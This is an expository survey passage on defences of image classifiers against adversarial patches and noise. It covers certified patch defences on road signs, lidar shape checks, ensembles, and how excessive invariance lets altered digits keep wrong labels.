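Road signs turned out to be harder to defend than ImageNet pictures. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, it certified only 4.8% of the pictures, because PatchCleanser's own masks can hide a sign's digits or symbol. On a smaller network, a single mask over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59%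 of pictures, compared with about 3% for one near the edge. None of the 651 speed limit pictures passed certification.

The researchers then trained the networks on pictures covered by random pairs of the same masks, choosing masks near the centre more often. Certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0% for ResNet-50 and from 1.7% to 53.5% for the smaller network. With the defence on, ResNet-50's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The ordinary networks in this comparison had no training on partly covered pictures. PatchCleanser's inventors did train their networks on such pictures, so the improvement over their version would be smaller. The results come from 2,000 test pictures and one training run per network.

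Another problem is that PatchCleanser's certificate starts from a clean picture with a known label, but a car on the road may only ever see the sign with the sticker on it. The car could check whether every pair of masks gives the same answer as the uncovered picture. But if the sticker has fooled the classifier, the mask that covers it restores the correct answer, so the answers disagree and the check fails. The defence may still return "stop", but it can't certify that answer.

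Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, found a way to certify some of these pictures. Their program looks for one mask after which the answer stays the same under any three further masks. They report a certified accuracy of 35.1% on ImageNet pictures that already contain a patch 16 pixels wide, whereas *PatchCURE* (2023), a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, could certify none. Such a patch covers only about 0.5% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture. The method could also need a lot of computation, since there are about 67,000 ways to choose up to four masks from a set of 36.

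### Several stickers, or a pair of glasses

The stop sign stickers in Eykholt's experiments were several separate blocks, so a certificate for one patch doesn't cover them. Xiang and colleagues extended their method to two patches by treating every possible pair of masks as a single mask, so certification has to check sets of up to four masks. On 500 ImageNet pictures, two patches were harder to certify against than one patch with the same total area. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each and 63.2% for one patch of 2%.

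Certified accuracy also depends on the patch's shape. It was 68.2% for a square, but 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture, including long thin strips. The defence needs masks of six different shapes to cover all these rectangles.

Eyeglass frames are a harder case because they cover little of the face but extend across most of its width. For a pair that fits inside a 160-by-60-pixel box, a rectangular mask hides 19% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, including both eyes. A mask shaped like the frames would hide less, and face alignment helps by putting the frames in nearly the same place every time. If a system blanked out this region in every photograph, glasses that stayed within it couldn't affect the network unless they disturbed the alignment. But the system would lose some evidence about everyone's identity, and an attacker could still put a patch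 on the forehead.

### Shape as a second opinion

A sticker can change a stop sign's colours but not its octagonal shape. In *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) therefore used one network to determine a sign's shape from lidar measurements. A second network then classified the camera picture, but could choose only among signs of that shape. Stop signs are the only octagonal signs in the German collection, so if the lidar network correctly identifies the octagon, a sticker cannot make the system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

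The lidar network identified the shape correctly 98.0% of the time. When the researchers put stickers on real signs, the shape measured by a lidar sensor did not change. But if the lidar network gets the shape wrong, the sign goes to the wrong group, and the second network cannot identify it correctly.

Having fewer possible answers also helps against faint noise. For a smoothed classifier with noise level σ, the certified limit is

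R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ is the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the second. Imagine a round speed limit sign with a probability of 0.6 for "50", 0.3 for "yield" and 0.1 for "80". With σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.19. Yield signs are triangular, so the lidar rules that answer out. The runner-up is then "80", and the limit doubles to 0.38.

The measured gains were mostly smaller. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

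| Signs | Noise level σ | Camera alone | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Round** | 0.25 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| **Round** | 1.0 | 31.7 | 35.5 |
| **Triangular** | 0.25 | 71.6 | 76.5 |
| **Triangular** | 1.0 | 20.4 | 32.8 |

These are results for separate groups of signs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that overall certified accuracy was about the same with and without lidar.

The certificates also cover only changes of small l2 size, and the researchers exclude larger patterns such as stickers from their threat model. The argument that the defence stops stickers relies instead on the lidar experiment and on the small number of signs with the same shape. This argument is convincing for stop signs but much weaker for speed limits, because all speed limit signs in the German collection are round. Shape therefore does nothing to prevent an attack like McAfee's, which caused one speed limit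 to be misread as another. In a small experiment, the researchers used maps to narrow the choices further, since a motorway, for example, has no stop signs.

An attacker could also target the lidar. In simulations, small changes to the measured points made the shape network give the wrong answer the attacker chose in 32% to 98% of attempts, depending on the shape. On a real sign, these changes would be differences in depth of about 1 to 3 cm. The researchers consider some of them visible, but a passing driver might not notice a 2 cm bump. Making one would take more work than putting up a sticker, and many cars have no lidar at all.

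### Networks that disagree

In 2019, Sharif and two co-workers proposed another kind of defence, called n-ML. They trained several networks to agree on ordinary pictures but to give different answers to the same adversarial picture. The system accepts an answer only if enough networks vote for it. If a pattern makes one network classify a sign as a speed limit sign, another as a yield sign and a third as a no-entry sign, no wrong answer gets enough votes.

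Ordinary ensembles offer less protection because separately trained networks often make the same mistake. But the n-ML networks were trained on small changes to images of digits, small photographs and German road signs, which doesn't show how they would vote on glasses or stickers. Even when the vote works, an attacker may still make the system return no answer. That would keep an impersonator out, but it could be enough for someone who wants a sign to go unrecognised.

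### An attacker who knows the defence

A defence can stop every existing pattern and still fail against a new one designed to get around it. A fair test gives the attacker full knowledge of the system and lets them design the pattern after the defence is complete. If *D* is the complete system, including its masks or votes, the attacker should maximise the loss of the whole system, L(D(x′), y), and not the loss of the network inside it. Wu and colleagues point out that more sophisticated attacks soon defeated many earlier defences.

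Saxena and colleagues report that their defended ResNet-50 correctly classified 85.7% of signs carrying an adversarial patch, but they designed those patches to fool the network without the masks. Against an attacker who designs the patch for the complete defence and also chooses its position, accuracy must lie between the certified 60.0% and 85.7%. PatchCleanser needs no separate test of this kind, because its certified accuracy is a lower limit for every attacker within the permitted patch size.

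Protection that arises by accident also needs to be tested against attacks designed to overcome it. Some cars' memory for signs makes hiding attacks harder, but the patterns that Wang and colleagues tried on those cars were not designed to defeat that memory.

| Defence | Tested against an attacker who knows it? | Main gap for glasses and stickers |
|---|---|---|
| **Training on rectangles** | Yes, with full access to the defended network | No proof, and face masks still fooled four of five systems |
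| **PatchCleanser, certified accuracy** | Yes, by proof | Larger patches, more patches than planned for, and attacks on the detector |
| **Mask-aware training, 60.0% certified** | Yes, by proof | As for PatchCleanser |
| **Mask-aware training, 85.7% under attack** | No | The patch targeted the undefended network |
| **MRCert, 35.1% certified** | Yes, by proof | Very small patches only |
| **Shape from lidar** | By proof for faint noise in the camera picture | No certificate for stickers, and no help between signs of the same shape |
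| **Networks trained to disagree** | Not with glasses or stickers | Training used small changes only |

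## Does more invariance make a classifier more secure?

Adversarial training, smoothing and masking are all meant to make a classifier ignore something an attacker might add, but ignoring more does not necessarily make it safer.

A linear classifier shows why more invariance could make a classifier more secure. Suppose it outputs "stop" whenever a weighted sum of the pixel values is positive. In one picture, the sign contributes +1 to the sum, and the contributions of 1,000 background pixels, each with a weight of +0.02 or −0.02, cancel out. An attacker can darken the background pixels with positive weights by 0.06 and brighten the others by 0.06. Each change lowers the sum by 0.0012, so together they lower it by 1.2 and the output changes. If the background weights were zero, the classifier would be invariant to the background, and the attacker would have to alter the sign.

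Making a classifier invariant to a change protects it against that change, but may not protect it against others. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports one comparison in which building in rotation equivariance cut the success rate of rotation attacks by 33% and of attacks combining rotations and shifts by 19%.

### Keeping the scores and swapping the picture

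Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can also run backwards, so that they could see what it ignores. This is difficult with most networks because their layers discard information. Their network turns a picture with *d* pixel values into *d* output numbers, and every list of output numbers corresponds to exactly one picture. On ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the rest have no effect on the classification. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to ResNet-18's 30.4% but worse than ResNet-50's 24.7%.

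To test what the scores leave out, the researchers ran two pictures, A and B, through the network. They combined the class scores of A with the remaining numbers of B and ran the network backwards:

x = F⁻¹(scores of A, remaining numbers of B)

The resulting picture looks like B but has exactly the same 1,000 scores as A. The researchers could do this with almost any two pictures. They also used a gradient search to get nearly the same result on ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't run backwards.

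A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which the network reduces to 1,000 scores, so some pictures must share the same scores. Surprisingly, these pictures include recognisable images of other objects. The experiment is more useful for diagnosing the network than for attacking it in practice, because it requires full access to the network and control over every pixel.

More training data would not necessarily help. In an artificial task, a network had to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10. It reached 100% accuracy, but researchers could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

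### Why cross-entropy allows this

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the cross-entropy loss. Training with this loss teaches a network to predict the training labels, and once one feature is enough to do that, using others reduces the loss very little.

They express this through mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much *a* reveals about *b*. Let *y* be the label, *s* the class scores and *n* the remaining numbers. Since the network loses nothing,

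I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

where the last term is what *n* adds for someone who already knows *s*. Training increases I(y; s). If the scores predict the training labels perfectly, the last term is zero, but *n* may still contain a second copy of the same information. This is what the researchers found. A new classifier trained only on the remaining numbers did even better than the original class scores.

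The unused copy matters when the feature that determines the scores disappears. The researchers showed this by adding one pixel to every training digit, in a position that revealed its class. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on these pictures, but without the pixel it got 73.8% of digits wrong. It was extremely invariant because it had learned to ignore the digit's shape. Anyone who could move the pixel could probably control its answer. Relying on fewer features therefore doesn't protect a classifier if each one can decide its answer. The pixel resembles the glasses that only one man in the face recognition training set wore.

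Their remedy is a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the remaining numbers, while the main network trains to make it fail. This pushes information about the label out of those numbers. When tested without the extra pixel, the invertible network's error fell from 57.1% to 34.7%. In a version where the background texture revealed the class during training, it fell from 73.7% to 60.0%. Both error rates are still very high for handwritten digits.

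### When people change the label and the model doesn't

Jacobsen and colleagues allowed changes of any size, while Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within the size limits that defences are supposed to withstand. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training pictures of other digits to line them up with the original, chose the most similar one, and changed the original to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor. The program did not use the models that the researchers later tested, so it could not select pictures because they fooled those models.

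Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people gave the digit the same new label. Changes to a limited number of pixels, typically about 25, succeeded for 55 of the 100 digits. When every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program's changes succeeded for 37% of the digits and the changes a researcher made by hand succeeded for 88%.

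The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of four models gave the new label when people had changed theirs. All four had agreed with people on 99% of the unaltered digits.

| Model | Few pixels changed | All pixels, by up to 0.3 | All pixels, by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Undefended** | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| **Adversarially trained, l∞ budget 0.3** | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| **Adversarially trained, l2 budget 2** | 27 | 5 | 19 |
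| **Binary-ABS, another defence** | 47 | 0 | 8 |

The defended models did worse than the undefended one in every column. Some entries involve larger changes than the defence was meant to resist, but the model with an l∞ budget of 0.3 scored 0% on changes within that budget. That column is based on few pictures, because the program changed how people labelled only 21% of the digits at this budget. The undefended network also got most of these pictures wrong, so the defences can't be responsible for all the errors.

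A further experiment supports the link with robustness. The researchers trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the altered digits, and even those with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network.

The researchers also tested a model with a certificate, a proof that it classifies at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 pictures that the program made within this limit, the model kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof is mathematically correct, but it defines the correct answer as the original label, even when people no longer see that digit in the picture.

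### Why no single budget fits

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives the picture *x* a new correct label. If the budget is larger than ε*(x), a model that keeps the same label for every change within the budget must mislabel at least one altered picture. If the budget is smaller, the budget can exclude larger changes that people would ignore.

Suppose that changing 20 pixels turns an image of a 3 into a 5, and that shifting the 3 sideways by one pixel changes 100 pixels. A model that keeps its answer whenever up to 20 pixels change has to call the 5 a 3. But covering the harmless shift takes a budget, meaning the number of changed pixels the model must tolerate, of at least 100. No budget can therefore cover the shift without making the model misread the 5, and budgets from 20 to 99 pixels cause the misreading without covering the shift.

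ε*(x) also varies from one picture to another. A 3 that is almost closed on the left needs only a small change to become an 8, while a 1 needs a much larger one. Giving each picture its own budget would solve this problem, but not the conflict between the strokes and the shift, because a budget limits only the size of a change, and label-preserving changes also differ in kind.

A better measure of distance would solve both problems if it always placed pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. But Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing such a measure is as hard as the original classification task, because anyone who had it could classify every picture perfectly by keeping one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest.

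Ordinary test scores can hide excessive invariance because MNIST contains only neat, centred digits, with few images that fall between one digit and another. A network can therefore score well using crude features. For example, the number of bright pixels has little to do with what makes a digit an 8, but it is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST, and noise of up to 0.4 per pixel does not destroy that clue.

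Adding harmless changes to the training images makes such shortcuts less useful. When the researchers combined adversarial noise with small rotations and shifts, the networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits. Networks trained with large noise budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

The study with human volunteers covered only digits, because in 2020 no networks for more complex pictures could withstand large changes to the image. There is some evidence that the problem extends to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which changing each pixel by up to 16 units out of 255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class.

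### Rotation against faint noise

Resisting one harmless change can make a network worse at resisting another. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) trained networks on randomly rotated pictures and then attacked them with faint noise. The wider the range of rotations in training, the more often the noise changed the answer. This also happened in networks with built-in rotation equivariance. Conversely, networks trained against stronger noise gave less consistent answers when the researchers rotated the pictures.

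The table shows VGG16's percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Rotations covered the full circle, and the noise could change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Random rotation | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 92.9 | 34.0 | 0.1 |
| **Rotation** | 85.0 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| **Noise** | 80.1 | 33.1 | 44.9 |
| **Rotation and noise together** | 54.6 | 53.7 | 32.8 |
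| **Rotation, then both in increasing amounts** | 66.6 | 63.0 | 37.2 |

Adding rotation to the noise training lowered accuracy under attack from 44.9% to 32.8%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures even more, from 80.1% to 54.6%. Of the unaltered pictures that each network classified correctly, the network trained on noise alone still classified about 56% correctly under attack, and the network trained on both noise and rotation about 60%. The combined network therefore did worse under attack because it classified fewer pictures correctly to begin with, not because it was easier to fool on those pictures.

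The table also shows little cost in the other direction, since noise training lowered accuracy on rotated pictures by less than one percentage point.

Training for one kind of change and then the other didn't work, because the network lost its resistance to the first. Kamath and colleagues had more success increasing the rotation range and the noise budget in steps. This improved all three scores compared with using the full amounts from the start (last two rows), so part of the conflict came from the training schedule. But the network still did worse on each kind of change than a network trained for that change alone. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reported a similar result. Alternating between kinds of training gave a better balance, but the paper's best method fell short of specialised networks in all but one setting.

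*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) suggests how resistance to shifts can conflict with resistance to noise. In its artificial task, one feature predicts the class reliably and many others predict it weakly. A model that relies on the reliable feature can resist faint noise. But shifts of up to three pixels can move that feature to any of 49 positions, where the model may confuse it with the weak ones. A model can resist the shifts by ignoring all 49 positions, but it must then rely on weak features, which noise can overwhelm more easily.

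Kamath and colleagues prove a limit for a related task, in which the strong feature indicates the right class with probability *p*. If a model is right under attack with probability at least 1 − η, its accuracy on rotated data is at most

η · p / (1 − p)

With *p* = 0.8, a model that is right 90% of the time under attack can correctly classify at most 40% of rotated data. The proof shows that the conflict between these two kinds of accuracy is unavoidable for some tasks, but not that recognizing road signs or faces is one of them.

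### A white dot and a black dot

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example with two classes, each containing a single picture. Both pictures have a grey background (0) and one dot in the same place. The dot is white (+1) in one picture and black (−1) in the other.

- A linear classifier can look only at the pixel with the dot. The two pictures are a distance of 2 apart and the boundary lies halfway between them, so an attacker needs a change of l2 size 1. This turns the dot grey, and people can't tell the class either.
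- Now require the classifier to give the same answer wherever the dot is. It can't favour any position, so its best choice is to give every pixel the same weight. It then responds only to the total brightness, which is +1 for the white dot and −1 for the black dot.
- To bring a total of +1 down to 0, the attacker can darken each of the *d* pixels by 1/d. The l2 size of this change is √(d · 1/d²) = 1/√d.

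That is 1/28, or about 0.036, for a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, and about 0.0045 for one of 224 by 224. The white dot is still clearly visible, but any slightly larger change makes the classifier label the picture "black".

Singla and colleagues prove that a very wide two-layer convolutional network that averages over all positions learns the same boundary. In their experiments, an ordinary convolutional network was about as fragile as the proof predicts.

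But other shift-invariant rules can be much harder to fool. One such rule adds the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and answers "white" if the sum is positive. Shifting the dot doesn't change the answer. To reach the rule's boundary, an attacker has to lower the white dot to 0.5 and darken another pixel to −0.5, a change of l2 size 0.71 however large the picture is. The theorem therefore describes what a particular kind of network learns, not a limit on every shift-invariant rule.

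The effect also appeared on real pictures. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, networks without convolution resisted faint noise better than shift-invariant ones, and making a convolutional network less shift-invariant made it more resistant. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, AlexNet and transformers resisted noise better than ResNet and VGG, which are more shift-invariant. This last comparison is weaker evidence because these networks differ in many other ways.

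Giving up shift invariance would be a bad trade-off for a camera in a moving car. The networks without convolution gave the same answer after a shift only 16% to 21% of the time. Giving it up may also be unnecessary, since in experiments with artificial data, shift invariance did no harm when the shifted copies added no new dimensions to the training data.

### Do people ignore the same things?

Researchers can also compare a network's invariances with people's by creating model metamers. A model metamer is an artificial picture that produces the same response in a chosen layer of the network as a natural photograph does. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should see the same object in the metamer and the photograph.

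*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 study of metamers by Feather and co-workers. Neither people nor other networks could recognise metamers from the last layers of ordinary networks. People found metamers from adversarially trained networks much easier to recognise.

Metamers stay fairly close to the original photograph, so Tausani and colleagues developed a search for more distant pictures. It maximizes the difference from the original at a chosen layer while keeping the response of one output unit, such as the unit for "cup", nearly the same. An image generator produces candidates and an evolutionary algorithm improves them, so the method doesn't need gradients.

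The pictures changed in different ways depending on where the researchers measured the difference. Maximising it in the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. In a middle layer it mainly changed texture and colour, and in a late layer it changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. These changes are closer to those a classifier should ignore than Jacobsen and colleagues' results might suggest, although the image generator also favours natural-looking pictures.

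Twenty-five people then tried to name the objects, choosing from 12 categories. At every layer tested, they recognised pictures from the adversarially trained network more often than those from the ordinary one. But the advantage shrank in later layers, because the adversarially trained network's pictures became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier. The adversarial training in this test used an l2 budget. With an l∞ budget, the pictures stayed easy to recognise or became easier in later layers, but the researchers tested recognition with other networks instead of people.

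These tests don't measure security directly, since a picture that people find hard to recognise is not necessarily useful to an attacker. The invariance was also only approximate. In one test of the adversarially trained network, the output unit's response fell by an average of 34%.

The metamer results and those of Tramèr and colleagues, whose adversarially trained networks gave the same answer as people less often, can both be true. A metamer has to match a whole layer of responses, while an altered digit only has to keep the same final answer. Adversarial training can make a network's internal responses more like human perception and still stop its answer from changing when a 3 becomes a 5. Tramèr and colleagues mention related evidence that it is hard to find two pictures with different correct labels but nearly identical scores in adversarially trained networks.

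Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to faint noise and makes many of its invariances easier for people to recognise. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures and, on digits, makes the network more likely to keep its answer after a change to the image has made that answer wrong. A classifier's security depends less on how much it ignores than on whether it ignores the changes that preserve a picture's label.
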